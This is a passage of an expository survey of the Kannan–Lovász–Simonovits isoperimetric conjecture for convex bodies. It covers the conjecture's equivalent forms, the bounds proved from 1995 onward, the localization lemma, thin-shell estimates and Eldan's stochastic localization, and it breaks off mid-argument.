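# The Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits conjecture: three decades of partial bounds and the proof of October 2026

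## What the conjecture says

The Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits (KLS) conjecture concerns how to cut a high-dimensional convex body in two so that the area of the cut is as small as possible relative to the volume of the smaller piece. Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits conjectured that this ratio for the best flat cut, one made along a hyperplane, is at most a constant factor larger than for the best cut of any shape, and that the same constant works in every dimension. They posed the conjecture in 1995, in *Isoperimetric Problems for Convex Bodies and a Localization Lemma*, while studying algorithms that estimate volumes. Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec (2026) proved it in *Presenting a proof of the Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits conjecture*. By then it had become a central problem of convex geometry, partly because two other well-known conjectures follow from it.

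### Cutting a body in two

A convex body is a bounded set in n-dimensional space that has nonzero volume and contains the whole segment between any two of its points. Examples include balls, cubes and simplices, the n-dimensional versions of the triangle and the tetrahedron. For a surface that cuts a convex body K into two parts, consider the ratio of the surface's (n−1)-dimensional area to the volume of the smaller part. The area includes only the surface inside K, not K's outer boundary. Dividing by volume matters because the area alone can be made arbitrarily small by cutting off a tiny piece of K. Kannan and colleagues instead divided the area by the product of the two parts' volumes over the volume of K, which changes the ratio by a factor of at most two.

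A body that is not convex can have cuts whose area is very small for the volumes they separate. In their survey *The Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits Conjecture*, Lee and Vempala (2018) use a dumbbell as an example, since a cut across the thin bar has a tiny area and leaves a large volume on each side. A convex body has no such neck. It can still be long and thin, like a pencil, and then a cut across the middle also has a small area for the volumes it separates, but that cut is flat. The conjecture is, in effect, that a convex body can have such cuts only if it is long in some direction.

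Flat cuts are exactly optimal for the Gaussian distribution and for the uniform distribution on a sphere. In general they are only nearly optimal, even for an equilateral triangle. In a triangle with sides of length 1, the shortest straight line that halves the area has length 0.707, but a circular arc around one corner halves it with length 0.673, about 5% less. The conjecture allows a constant factor because the best surface in high dimensions can be very different from a hyperplane.

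### Log-concave measures, isotropic position and ψ_n

Most work on the problem concerns log-concave probability measures, a wider class than the uniform measures on convex bodies. A probability measure is log-concave if it has a density of the form e^(−V), where V is convex and may take the value +∞. Setting V constant on a convex body K and infinite outside it gives the uniform measure on K. Setting V(x) = |x|²/2, plus a constant, gives the standard Gaussian. The wider class is convenient because it is closed under common operations such as projection and the addition of independent random vectors. For example, projecting the uniform measure on a cube to a plane generally gives a measure that is not uniform on any set but is still log-concave.

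The pencil shows that the size of a cut depends on the body's shape as well as its convexity, so a normalization has to remove the effect of length. The covariance matrix Cov(μ) gives the variance of a random point X in the direction of any unit vector θ, since the variance of ⟨X,θ⟩ is ⟨Cov(μ)θ,θ⟩. Its largest eigenvalue, ‖Cov(μ)‖, is the variance in the widest direction. A measure is isotropic if its mean is zero and its covariance matrix is the identity, so that the variance is 1 in every direction. Any convex body can be made isotropic by a shift and a linear change of coordinates, which for example turn a long box into a cube.

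For a measure μ, write μ⁺(A) for the boundary measure of a set A, the analogue of surface area: the mass in a layer of thickness ε around A, divided by ε, as ε shrinks to zero. The isoperimetric constant ψ_μ is then the reciprocal of the cost of the cheapest cut:

1/ψ_μ = the infimum over sets A of μ⁺(A) / min{μ(A), 1 − μ(A)}.

The KLS constant ψ_n is the supremum of ψ_μ over all isotropic log-concave measures μ in dimension n. A large ψ_μ means that some cut divides μ into two parts whose shared boundary is small relative to the smaller part. The conjecture is that there is a number C such that ψ_n ≤ C for every n.

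This formulation doesn't mention hyperplanes because isotropy determines, up to a constant factor, the smallest isoperimetric ratio a flat cut can have (the measure of the cut's boundary divided by the measure of the smaller side). The ratio of a flat cut depends only on the distribution of X along the direction perpendicular to it, which is a one-dimensional log-concave distribution with variance 1. In their lecture notes *Isoperimetric inequalities in high-dimensional convex sets*, Klartag and Lehec (2024) explain that such a density stays above a positive constant near the mean and below Ce^(−c|x|) everywhere, and deduce that every cut of the line has a ratio of at least a positive constant. A cut through the mean also has a ratio of at most a constant. So "flat cuts are nearly best" is equivalent to "every cut of an isotropic log-concave measure has a ratio of at least a positive constant".

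Without the normalization, the best flat cut has an isoperimetric ratio of about 1/√‖Cov(μ)‖. Kannan and colleagues showed that a hyperplane through the centre of gravity, perpendicular to the direction of greatest variance, has a ratio of at most 10/√α in their normalization, where α is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of K. They conjectured that no surface improves on this by more than a constant factor.

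### Three equivalent forms

Analysts usually meet the conjecture as a statement about functions. The Poincaré constant C_P(μ) is the smallest number for which

Var_μ(f) ≤ C_P(μ) · ∫ |∇f|² dμ

for every locally Lipschitz function f. When C_P is small, a function that changes slowly from point to point cannot vary much over the whole space. A dumbbell has a huge Poincaré constant, since a function can equal 0 on one lump and 1 on the other and have a gradient only inside the bar, where there is hardly any mass. The reciprocal λ₁ = 1/C_P is the spectral gap, the smallest positive eigenvalue of the Laplace operator that belongs to μ, and it sets the rate at which heat spreads evenly through the measure.

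Bizeul and colleagues list three forms of the conjecture for a random point X of an isotropic convex body K in dimension n, with constants c and C that depend on neither K nor n:

- **Isoperimetry.** Every surface that cuts K in two has area at least c times the volume of the smaller part.
- **Poincaré inequality.** Var f(X) ≤ C · E|∇f(X)|² for every smooth function f.
- **Concentration.** If f has mean zero and is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ |x − y|, then P(|f(X)| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−ct) for every t > 0.

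Each form implies the next for any measure, convex or not. Jeff Cheeger's 1970 argument derives the Poincaré inequality from isoperimetry. Applying the isoperimetric inequality to the level sets of a function g gives ∫|g − m| dμ ≤ ψ_μ ∫|∇g| dμ, where m is the median of g. Let f have median zero, let f₊ be its positive part, and take g = f₊². The gradient of g is 2f₊∇f₊, so ∫f₊² dμ ≤ 2ψ_μ ∫f₊|∇f₊| dμ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives ∫f₊² dμ ≤ 4ψ_μ² ∫|∇f₊|² dμ. The same bound holds for the negative part, and adding the two gives C_P ≤ 4ψ_μ². Mikhail Gromov and Vitali Milman proved that the Poincaré inequality implies exponential concentration.

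The reverse implications require convexity. Emanuel Milman's *On the role of Convexity in Isoperimetry, Spectral Gap and Concentration* (2007) gives simple examples of how they fail without it. On the interval [−1,1], take a density proportional to |x|^a with 0 < a < 1. The density vanishes at zero, so a cut there has zero boundary measure and ψ_μ is infinite, yet C_P is finite. In another example, the measure is supported on two separate pieces of a set of bounded diameter. Concentration holds because Lipschitz functions cannot vary much on such a set, but C_P is infinite because a function can take a different constant value on each piece.

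In 1982 Peter Buser proved a converse to Cheeger's inequality for curved spaces whose curvature is bounded below, and in 2004 Michel Ledoux gave a version whose constants do not depend on the dimension. Milman then proved that for log-concave measures, even weak concentration implies isoperimetry. A bound on the average deviation of 1-Lipschitz functions from their means is enough to give the Poincaré and isoperimetric inequalities, with comparable constants.

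Klartag and Lehec give a short version of the proof. They take as given a deep theorem that, for a log-concave measure, the least boundary measure of a set is a concave function of the set's mass. It is therefore enough to consider cuts into two equal halves. They take a half A with nearly the smallest possible boundary and let heat flow from the function that equals 1 on A and 0 elsewhere, for a time equal to a small multiple of ψ_μ². Because the measure is log-concave, the smoothed function has slope at most of order 1/ψ_μ. Little heat crosses the small boundary in that time, so the function's variance stays above 1/8. Multiplying the function by ψ_μ and a suitable constant makes it 1-Lipschitz, with variance of order ψ_μ². Any bound on the variance of 1-Lipschitz functions therefore bounds ψ_μ.

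The sharpest known comparison for log-concave measures is

1/4 ≤ ψ_μ² / C_P(μ) ≤ π.

The left side is Cheeger's inequality, and the right side comes from De Ponti and Mondino's *Sharp Cheeger-Buser type inequalities in RCD(K,∞) spaces* (2019). The dimension does not appear in either inequality, so a bound on either constant gives a bound on the other.

In terms of C_P the conjecture takes a compact form that needs no isotropic position. For every log-concave measure μ,

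‖Cov(μ)‖ ≤ C_P(μ) ≤ C · ‖Cov(μ)‖.

The left inequality is easy to prove. The linear function f(x) = ⟨x,θ⟩ has a gradient of length 1 everywhere, so C_P is at least the variance of f, which is largest when θ is the widest direction. The right inequality is the conjecture, and it means that linear functions are the worst case for the Poincaré inequality up to a constant, just as their level sets, the hyperplanes, are the best cuts up to a constant.

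### The Gaussian, the cube and the exponentials

For the standard Gaussian, C_P = 1, which is the variance of each coordinate, so linear functions are the worst case. A hyperplane through the origin minimizes the ratio of boundary measure to the mass of the smaller side. Its boundary measure is 1/√(2π) and each side has mass 1/2, so the ratio is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. Hence ψ_μ² = π/2, well inside the range between 1/4 and π.

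The Poincaré constant of a product measure is the largest of the constants of its factors, so the cube has the same constant as an interval. An interval of length L has variance L²/12 and Poincaré constant L²/π², with half a period of a cosine as the extremal function. Isotropic position requires variance 1, so L = √12 and the isotropic cube has C_P = 12/π² ≈ 1.22 in every dimension, slightly more than the value 1 that linear functions give.

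The gap is larger for exponential variables. Let Y have density e^(−y) on the positive half-line and put X = Y − 1, which has mean 0 and variance 1. For a log-concave measure in one dimension, half-lines minimize the ratio of boundary density to the smaller of the two masses on either side. The density of Y at a point a and the mass beyond a are both e^(−a), so this ratio is exactly 1 for every cut beyond the median. It is larger for cuts before the median. Therefore ψ_μ = 1, and Cheeger's inequality gives C_P ≤ 4. In fact C_P = 4, because the variance of the test function e^(sy) and its average squared slope both go to infinity as s approaches 1/2, and their ratio tends to 4. A product of n such variables is isotropic and also has C_P = 4, so the constant C in the conjecture must be at least 4.

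The single exponential also attains the lower bound in the comparison, with ψ_μ²/C_P = 1/4. This is possible only because its support is unbounded. In *The equality case in Cheeger's and Buser's inequalities on RCD spaces*, De Ponti, Mondino and Semola (2020) proved that equality in Cheeger's inequality never occurs on a space of finite diameter with curvature bounded below, a class that includes convex bodies. They also found several unbounded spaces where equality does occur.

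Before 1995 the standard estimate for a convex body used its diameter. Henri Poincaré proved an inequality of this kind in the 1890s in dimensions 2 and 3, and in 1960 Lawrence Payne and Hans Weinberger found the best constant:

C_P ≤ diam(K)² / π².

An interval attains this bound and a long thin box nearly does, so no bound that depends only on the diameter can be better. The bound is very weak for round bodies in high dimension.

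| Isotropic measure in dimension n | C_P | Squared diameter | Payne–Weinberger bound on C_P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | 1 | infinite | none |
| Cube | 12/π² ≈ 1.22 | 12n | 12n/π² ≈ 1.22n |
| Product of centred exponentials | 4 | infinite | none |

In dimension 1,000 the diameter bound for the cube is about 1,216, a thousand times too large. The bound is worse for the isotropic regular simplex, whose squared diameter is 2(n+1)(n+2), and reaches about 200,000 in the same dimension. The cube's bound is loose because its corners are far apart but almost no mass lies near them. Its diagonal has length √(12n), yet the position of a random point along that diagonal has standard deviation 1 in every dimension. The KLS conjecture replaces the diameter with the covariance, which measures how the mass is spread.

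### Why the question arose in volume computation

In 1989 Martin Dyer, Alan Frieze and Kannan found a randomized algorithm that estimates the volume of a convex body K in a number of steps polynomial in the dimension. It starts from a ball inside K and intersects K with a series of larger concentric balls, each with twice the volume of the one before. Each intersection has at most twice the volume of the previous one. For each consecutive pair, the algorithm draws random points from the larger set and counts what fraction fall in the smaller one. It then multiplies these fractions together. The method requires points that are close to uniformly distributed in a convex body, and it uses a random walk to draw them.

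The ball walk is one such walk. Each step draws a random point y from a ball of small radius δ around the current point x. The walk moves to y if y lies in K and otherwise stays at x. Over many steps, the distribution of its position approaches the uniform distribution on K. In a dumbbell this can take a very long time, because a walk that starts in one lump can reach the other only through the bar, and from most points a step does not come near the bar.

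The conductance of a set S with at most half the volume is the probability that a single step from a random point of S leaves S, and the conductance φ of the walk is the smallest such probability. If φ = 1/1000, a walk that starts at a random point of some region stays there for about a thousand steps on average. Lovász and Simonovits proved that after t steps the distance from the uniform distribution is at most √M · (1 − φ²/2)^t, where M measures how uneven the starting distribution was. The number of steps needed to get close to uniform therefore lies, up to constants, between 1/φ and (1/φ²) log M.

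A step of the ball walk can leave S only from within distance δ of the boundary of S. The volume of that layer is roughly δ times the boundary's area, so the chance of leaving depends on the ratio of the boundary's area to the volume of S. Lee and Vempala describe how a lower bound on this ratio for all cuts, together with a bound on how much the steps from nearby points overlap, gives a lower bound on φ. A proved bound on ψ_n therefore guarantees a limit on how long the program has to run.

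### Thin shell and slicing

The thin-shell conjecture concerns the length of a random vector. If X is isotropic then E|X|² = n, so |X| is typically about √n. The conjecture is that Var(|X|²) ≤ Cn for every isotropic log-concave X. It follows from KLS by testing the Poincaré inequality on f(x) = |x|², whose gradient is 2x:

Var(|X|²) ≤ C_P · E|2X|² = 4C_P · E|X|² = 4n · C_P.

Since (|X| − √n)² = (|X|² − n)² / (|X| + √n)² ≤ (|X|² − n)²/n, the average of (|X| − √n)² is at most 4C_P. If C_P stays bounded, most of the mass lies in a shell of constant thickness around the sphere of radius √n. Direct computation gives Var(|X|²) = 2n for the Gaussian, 0.8n for the cube and 8n for the product of exponentials. The question came out of the search for a central limit theorem for convex bodies, because when the mass lies in a thin shell, the distribution of X along most directions is close to Gaussian.

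In the 1980s, Jean Bourgain asked what is now called the slicing problem, which is whether there is a positive constant such that every convex body of volume one, in any dimension, has a hyperplane section of at least that area. The area of a central section of such a body is about 1 divided by the body's standard deviation in the direction perpendicular to the section, so a large section exists exactly when the body is narrow in some direction.

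Ronen Eldan and Klartag proved that the thin-shell conjecture implies a positive answer to the slicing problem, and Keith Ball and Van Hoang Nguyen gave a more direct route from KLS to slicing. KLS is therefore the strongest of the three conjectures and slicing the weakest. Deriving thin shell from KLS requires only one function, |x|², while KLS concerns all functions. Eldan (2012), in *Thin Shell Implies Spectral Gap up to Polylog*, nevertheless proved a converse with a loss, showing that the best bounds in the two problems agree up to powers of log n. Both of the weaker conjectures were proved before KLS.

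### Two constants and two conventions

Some papers bound ψ_n and others bound C_P, which is comparable to the square of ψ_n, so the same expression can stand for results of different strength. Klartag's bound of 2023 is ψ_n ≤ C√(log n), or C_P ≤ C log n. Letwin (2026) improved this in *The KLS constant is O(log^{1/4} n)*, and Bizeul and colleagues write the improved bound as C_P ≤ C√(log n). Its right-hand side is the same as in Klartag's bound on ψ_n, but the result is stronger. A reader can tell which quantity a paper bounds by how it scales, since stretching a measure by a factor of 2 doubles ψ_μ and quadruples C_P.

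The meaning of ψ has also changed. Kannan and colleagues used it for the smallest ratio of a cut's boundary measure to the measure of its smaller side, and Lee and Vempala do the same in their survey. Under this definition, the conjecture is that ψ stays above a positive constant. Lee and Vempala's earlier paper, *Eldan's Stochastic Localization and the KLS Conjecture* (2016), uses ψ for the reciprocal, as does most later work. The conjecture is then that, for isotropic measures, ψ stays below a constant that does not depend on the dimension.

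## The first bounds, 1995 to 2011

In the early 1990s the best bound on ψ_μ, like Payne and Weinberger's bound on C_P, used the diameter. Dyer and Frieze proved that ψ_μ ≤ d/2 when μ is uniform on a convex body of diameter d. An isotropic convex body lies in a ball of radius n + 1, so in general their result gives only a bound of about n.

The main theorem of Kannan and colleagues replaces the diameter with M, the average distance of a point of K from its centre of gravity:

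ψ_μ ≤ 2M / ln 2.

In isotropic position the average of |X|² is n, so M ≤ √n and ψ_μ ≤ 2.9√n. Bobkov (2007), in *On Isoperimetric Constants for Log-Concave Probability Distributions*, noted that the proof easily extends to all log-concave measures, which gives ψ_n ≤ C√n (C_P ≤ Cn).

### The localization lemma

The proof rests on a lemma that Lovász and Simonovits had published in 1993, which turns an inequality between n-dimensional integrals into one between integrals along a segment. A needle is a segment [a,b] together with a nonnegative linear function ℓ on it, and integrals over the needle carry the weight ℓ^(n−1). It represents an infinitely thin truncated cone, whose cross-section has area proportional to ℓ^(n−1). The lemma says that if two functions g and h both have a positive integral over n-dimensional space, then there is a needle on which both still have a positive integral:

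∫₀¹ ℓ(t)^(n−1) g((1−t)a + tb) dt > 0, and likewise for h.

The proof cuts space repeatedly. Each step divides the current region with a hyperplane that splits the integral of g into two equal halves, so that integral stays positive on both sides. The integral of h is positive on at least one side, and the next step cuts that side.

Each cut can be made through any chosen flat of dimension n − 2 (a line, if n = 3) and still halve the integral of g. Rotating a hyperplane about the flat by half a turn swaps its two sides, so the difference between their integrals changes sign and must be zero at some point. The proof cuts in turn through each of the countably many flats on which two coordinates have fixed rational values. If a piece of dimension two or more survived all the cuts, one of these flats would pass through its interior, and the cut through that flat would have split the piece, so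 only a segment or a point can remain.

The weight comes from the cross-sections of the shrinking bodies. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, the (n−1)-th root of a convex body's cross-sectional volume is concave along any direction, and this remains true in the limit. Replacing the concave function with a linear one takes a longer argument, which *The Localization Method for High-Dimensional Inequalities* (Kook and Vempala, 2025) gives in full. Kannan and colleagues remark that cylinders or untruncated cones would not be enough, and that preserving the signs of three integrals would require two-dimensional pieces instead of needles.

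### How the lemma gives √n

Divide K into parts K₁ and K₂ separated by a layer K₃ of thickness ε, and put the origin at the centre of gravity. The theorem follows, as ε goes to zero, from the inequality

vol(K₁) · vol(K₂) ≤ (1/(ε ln 2)) · vol(K₃) · ∫_K |x| dx.

Let f₁, f₂ and f₃ be the indicator functions of K₁, K₂ and K₃, and let f₄ be |x|/(ε ln 2) on K. If the inequality fails, some number A lies strictly between ∫f₄/∫f₂ and ∫f₁/∫f₃, so f₁ − A·f₃ and A·f₂ − f₄ both have positive integrals. By the lemma, there is a needle on which both integrals are also positive. Multiplying ∫f₁ > A∫f₃ by A∫f₂ > ∫f₄ shows that the inequality fails on this needle too, so proving the inequality for needles is enough. A further reduction replaces the weight ℓ^(n−1) with an exponential e^(γt), which removes the dimension from the problem.

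The remaining step is a calculation on an interval. If the mass of a needle is spread over a length s, a gap of width ε in the middle contains at least about ε/s times the mass of the smaller side. The average of |x| over the needle is at least a constant times s, wherever the needle lies, which offsets the factor 1/s. The constant ln 2 is the average distance of a standard exponential variable from its median, and very long exponential needles show that it cannot be improved in the one-dimensional inequality. When the layer meets the needle in several gaps, the proof adds the inequalities for each gap. At least one gap separates any point of K₁ on the needle from any point of K₂ on it, so the sum accounts for the whole product on the left-hand side.

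The 1995 paper also contains the bound ψ_μ ≤ 2χ, where χ is the average over x in K of the length of the longest segment in K with midpoint x. In an isotropic ball, most points lie so close to the surface that this length is of constant order, so the bound has the right order. For the isotropic simplex it gives order n, which is worse than the main theorem's bound. Bobkov and Cordero-Erausquin (2016) found an estimate that combines and refines the two bounds.

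### What bisection loses

Bobkov put the method in a form that shows its limits. Let g be a nonnegative continuous function on n-dimensional space. If ψ_ν ≤ ∫g dν for every needle ν, meaning a log-concave measure supported on a line, then ψ_μ ≤ 2∫g dμ for every log-concave μ. Since ψ_ν is comparable to the standard deviation of ν on a line, the average of g over each needle must be at least about that large. A constant function fails this condition because needles can be arbitrarily long. A multiple of |x| meets it, but its average over an isotropic measure is of order √n, so the resulting bound on ψ_μ is also of order √n.

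Isotropy does little to limit the variance of a needle. Every projection of μ to a line has variance 1, but a needle is the limit of thin slices of μ, and its variance can be much larger. Lee and Vempala point out that it could in principle be as large as the trace of the covariance matrix, which is n in isotropic position. A needle with variance n has ψ_ν of order √n. Each cut must halve a given integral, which leaves no control over the shape of the final pieces. Long needles seem unlikely if the cuts have random directions, which is one of the ideas behind Eldan's stochastic localization.

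### Bobkov's thin-shell inequality

Bobkov kept the deterministic lemma and chose a better g. For an isotropic measure the choice is

g(x) = C · | |x|² − n |^(1/2),

which is small near the sphere of radius √n. To see why it works, write the points of a needle as a + ξθ, where θ is a unit vector along the needle and a is perpendicular to θ. Then |x|² = |a|² + ξ². If ξ runs over an interval of length s, then ξ² changes by at least s²/4, so a long needle cannot stay close to the sphere. Bobkov made this precise using the fact that the different moments of a quadratic polynomial are comparable under any log-concave measure. The average of g over a needle is therefore at least the needle's standard deviation, once C is large enough. Jensen's inequality bounds the average of g over μ, and the result is

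ψ_μ ≤ C · Var(|X|²)^(1/4).

Up to a constant, Bobkov's inequality is never worse than the 1995 bound, since Var(|X|²) ≤ E|X|⁴ and, for log-concave measures, E|X|⁴ is at most a constant times (E|X|)⁴. It can be much better, as for the isotropic ball, where Var(|X|²) = 4n/(n+4) < 4. There Bobkov's inequality gives a constant bound, while the 1995 bound, which uses the average distance, is of order √n.

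If the thin-shell conjecture holds, Var(|X|²) is of order n and the inequality gives ψ_n ≤ Cn^(1/4). Bobkov obtained this bound for measures in which the squares of different coordinates are never positively correlated. Even a perfect thin-shell estimate would not improve the order of the bound this argument gives, because a shell of radius √n and thickness 1 contains straight segments of length about 2√2 · n^(1/4), and the argument does not exclude needles that lie along them.

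### From n^(1/2) to n^(5/12)

The thin-shell width σ is the standard deviation of |X|. Bobkov's inequality implies ψ_μ ≤ C · n^(1/4) · √σ, so a bound of order n^s on σ gives a bound of order n^(1/4 + s/2) on ψ_n. The trivial estimate σ ≤ √n only recovers the exponent 1/2.

Klartag proved the first non-trivial estimate in *A Central Limit Theorem for Convex Sets* by showing that projections of X to typical subspaces of suitable dimension k are almost rotationally symmetric. A rotationally symmetric log-concave density in dimension k has most of its mass in a shell whose thickness is about 1/√k of its radius. The length of a random projection is close to √(k/n) · |X|, so |X| is also concentrated. At first the method allowed only k of order log n, so the improvement over √n was logarithmic. In *Power-law estimates for the central limit theorem for convex sets*, Klartag then used concentration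 of measure on the group of rotations to allow k to be a power of n.

Bruno Fleury improved the exponent by averaging over all subspaces of a given dimension and following the moments of |X|. Guédon and Milman (2010), in *Interpolating Thin-Shell and Sharp Large-Deviation Estimates For Isotropic Log-Concave Measures*, added a sharper bound on how quickly the density of a projection can change as the subspace rotates. They also chose the best dimension k separately for each moment. Their result is

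P(| |X| − √n | ≥ t√n) ≤ C · exp(−c√n · min(t³, t)) for every t ≥ 0.

The right-hand side becomes small once t³√n is large, which happens when t is well above n^(−1/6). The width is therefore at most of order n^(−1/6) · √n = n^(1/3).

| Thin-shell estimate | Width σ, at most of order | Resulting bound on ψ_n |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | n^(1/2) | n^(1/2) |
| Klartag, first estimate | n^(1/2) / (log n)^(1/2) | n^(1/2) / (log n)^(1/4) |
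| Klartag, power law | n^(2/5+ε), for any ε > 0 | n^(9/20+ε/2) |
| Fleury | n^(3/8) | n^(7/16) |
| Guédon and Milman | n^(1/3) | n^(5/12) |
| Thin-shell conjecture | constant | n^(1/4) |

The exponent 5/12 usually quoted for this period is therefore correct. It is the sum of 1/4 and 1/6, and Guédon and Milman state it as a corollary. The corresponding bound on the Poincaré constant is C_P ≤ Cn^(5/6). They also proved that when X has Gaussian-type tails in every direction, the width falls to n^(1/4) and the exponent for ψ_μ falls to 3/8.

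### Bodies for which the conjecture was known

Mathematicians proved a bound independent of the dimension for some families of bodies. The most studied family is the ℓ_p balls, each defined by |x₁|^p + … + |x_n|^p ≤ 1. It includes the cross-polytope (p = 1), the Euclidean ball (p = 2) and, in the limit p → ∞, the cube.

Rafał Latała and Jakub Wojtaszczyk proved the conjecture for ℓ_p balls with p ≥ 2. For these p, there is a map T from the standard Gaussian onto the isotropic ℓ_p ball that stretches distances by at most a constant factor L. The gradient of f∘T is then at most L times the gradient of f, and since the Gaussian has Poincaré constant 1, the ball's is at most L². The argument fails for p < 2, because a coordinate of a random point then has heavier tails than a Gaussian, and Bobkov's 2007 bound for this range was only n^(1/4). Sodin proved the conjecture for p < 2 in *An isoperimetric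 inequality on the ℓ_p balls*, using isoperimetric inequalities by Bobkov and by Barthe, Cattiaux and Roberto.

Kolesnikov and Milman (2014), in *Remarks on the KLS conjecture and Hardy-type inequalities*, found a shorter proof for p between 1 and 2, and for larger p below any fixed limit. It compares the ball with a product measure, whose Poincaré constant is easy to bound. They also showed that, for a convex body K with its centre of gravity at the origin,

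Var_K(f) ≤ (4/n²) ∫ ⟨x,∇f⟩² dμ + 2 Var_∂K(f),

where μ is uniform on K and Var_∂K is the variance at the point where the ray from the origin through a random point of K meets the boundary. The proof integrates the divergence of the vector field f(x)²·x. If K is isotropic and f is 1-Lipschitz, the first term is at most 4/n. A constant bound on the variance of such functions on the boundary would therefore have been enough for the whole conjecture.

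Franck Barthe and Paweł Wolff proved the conjecture for the simplex, and Nolwen Huet proved it for convex bodies of revolution. It also holds for linear images and Cartesian products of bodies already known to satisfy it. Dominique Bakry and Michel Émery had earlier proved C_P ≤ 1/t for measures with density e^(−V), where V(x) − t|x|²/2 is convex for some t > 0. This bound becomes useless as t approaches zero. For unconditional bodies, which are symmetric under reflection in every coordinate hyperplane, Klartag proved ψ_μ ≤ C log n. Mikulincer and Zadik proved the first dimension-free bound for these bodies in 2026.

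Kolesnikov and Milman (2016), in *The KLS Isoperimetric Conjecture for Generalized Orlicz Balls*, treated bodies that need not have any symmetry. A generalized Orlicz ball is a set of the form

K_E = {x : V₁(x₁) + … + V_n(x_n) ≤ E},

where each V_i is a convex function of one variable. They normalize the functions so that each V_i has minimum 0 and e^(−V_i) is a probability density with mean zero. The theorem applies to a certain range of levels E, which includes 1 plus the average of V₁(x₁) + … + V_n(x_n) under the product of these densities. It gives

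√C_P(K_E) ≤ C · log(e + min(A, n)) · √‖Cov(K_E)‖,

where A measures how fast the V_i grow: it is the root mean square of y·V_i′(y), averaged over i and over y drawn from e^(−V_i). If each V_i is a power of |y|, with exponents between 1 and P that may differ from one coordinate to the next and between positive and negative y, the factor is at most C log(e + P). That proves the conjecture for these bodies in every dimension, for fixed P. With no limit on the growth the factor is log n.

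The proof begins with the product measure, for which a constant bound holds because each factor is one-dimensional. It transfers concentration from this measure to a thin layer around the boundary of K_E, then to the boundary, and then to the interior. The last step applies Milman's theorem that concentration implies isoperimetry for convex bodies. Only the transfer to the thin layer uses the product structure. Without that structure, the same steps show that every log-concave measure has a level set with the same Poincaré constant up to a logarithmic factor.

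The proven cases made the conjecture more plausible, since they include bodies as different as the ball, the cube and the simplex, but they gave much less guidance on how to prove it in general. Kolesnikov and Milman observed that the earlier results typically rely heavily on symmetry. Their own theorem relies instead on a sum of one-variable functions. A general convex body has neither structure, and the best bound for such bodies in 2011 was still n^(5/12).

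## Eldan's stochastic localization and the n^(1/4) bound, 2012 to 2017

Eldan (2012), in *Thin Shell Implies Spectral Gap up to Polylog via a Stochastic Localization Scheme*, replaced the hyperplane cuts of the localization lemma with a random process that changes a measure gradually. The measure of each set stays the same on average, and the proof stops the process while the measure is still spread over all n dimensions. Bizeul (2023), in *On the Log-Sobolev Constant of Log-Concave Vectors*, observes that the improvements of the KLS bound from 2020 to 2023 all rely on this process and on controlling the covariance matrix along it. Lee and Vempala simplified the process in *Eldan's Stochastic Localization and the KLS Conjecture*, posted in December 2016.

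### The process

A hyperplane cut that halves a measure doubles the density on one side and sets it to zero on the other. If a coin toss decides which side survives, the measure of every set stays constant on average. Eldan's process has the same property but takes much smaller steps. Let p be the density, a its barycentre (the mean of a random point), and w a random vector with the standard Gaussian distribution. One step multiplies p(x) by

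1 + √h · ⟨x − a, w⟩,

where h is a very small number. The factor is slightly above 1 on the side of the barycentre toward which w points, and slightly below 1 on the other side. The total mass remains 1 because x − a has mean zero under p. Averaging over w gives back p(x).

As h goes to zero, the steps turn into a stochastic differential equation,

dp_t(x) = p_t(x) · ⟨x − a_t, dB_t⟩, with p_0 = p.

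Here B_t is a Brownian motion in n dimensions, whose increment over time h is a Gaussian vector with variance h in each direction. The same Brownian motion drives the equation at every point x. The random measure with density p_t is called μ_t, and its barycentre and covariance matrix are a_t and A_t.

The equation has an explicit solution. Multiplying a density by 1 + y adds about y − y²/2 to its logarithm. In one step y² has average h|x − a|², and over many steps the deviations from this average cancel. Therefore

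d log p_t(x) = ⟨x − a_t, dB_t⟩ − ½|x − a_t|² dt.

Expanding the square gives only one term that is quadratic in x, namely −½|x|² dt, and that term is not random. The solution is

p_t(x) = (1/Z_t) · p(x) · exp(⟨θ_t, x⟩ − t|x|²/2), with dθ_t = dB_t + a_t dt,

where Z_t makes the total mass 1. At time t the measure is thus the original one multiplied by a Gaussian factor with variance 1/t in every direction. Chance affects only the centre of the Gaussian, θ_t/t. As t grows, the Gaussian narrows and μ_t concentrates around a random point, which has distribution μ.

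Lee and Vempala compare stochastic localization with an algorithm for computing volumes that starts from a narrow Gaussian restricted to a convex body and widens it until it is nearly uniform on the body. Localization runs in the opposite direction, from the original measure to a narrow Gaussian.

Since the increments dB_t have mean zero, p_t(x) is a martingale, meaning its expected future value equals its present value. Its integral over a set S, μ_t(S), is therefore also a martingale, so E[μ_t(S)] = μ(S) for every t.

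Klartag and Lehec give another description of the same process. A hidden point X is drawn from μ, and the observation at time t is X plus a Gaussian vector with variance 1/t in each direction. Then μ_t is the conditional distribution of X given that observation, and μ_t(S) is the conditional probability that X lies in S. At time zero the noise is infinite, so the conditional distribution is μ itself. As t grows, the noise falls and the distribution narrows around X. Klartag and Lehec credit Klartag and Eli Putterman with first stating this description explicitly for Eldan's process.

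If μ is the standard Gaussian, then μ_t is a Gaussian with covariance Id/(1 + t), where Id is the identity matrix. At time 1 the variance in every direction has fallen to one half.

### How control of the covariance bounds ψ_n

A measure with density e^(−V) is t-strongly log-concave if V(x) − t|x|²/2 is convex. When μ is log-concave, the Gaussian factor makes μ_t t-strongly log-concave. Such measures have good isoperimetry in every dimension: for every set S,

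μ_t⁺(S) ≥ c√t · min{μ_t(S), 1 − μ_t(S)}.

Needles are good enough to prove this inequality, because the Gaussian factor prevents a long needle from having a large variance.

Now take a set S with μ(S) = 1/2. For log-concave measures it is enough to consider such sets. The density at each point of the boundary of S is constant on average, so the boundary measure is too:

μ⁺(S) = E[μ_t⁺(S)] ≥ c√t · E[min{μ_t(S), 1 − μ_t(S)}].

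Stopping later improves the factor √t but worsens the minimum, which goes to zero as μ_t concentrates on one side of the boundary.

To see how long the minimum stays large, write g_t = μ_t(S). Integrating the equation for p_t over S gives

dg_t = ⟨v_t, dB_t⟩, where v_t = ∫_S (x − a_t) dμ_t.

The component of v_t in the direction of a unit vector θ is the integral of ⟨x − a_t, θ⟩ over S. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most the standard deviation of μ_t in that direction, so |v_t|² ≤ ‖A_t‖. Up to time t, g_t therefore moves like a one-dimensional Brownian motion that has run for a time of at most

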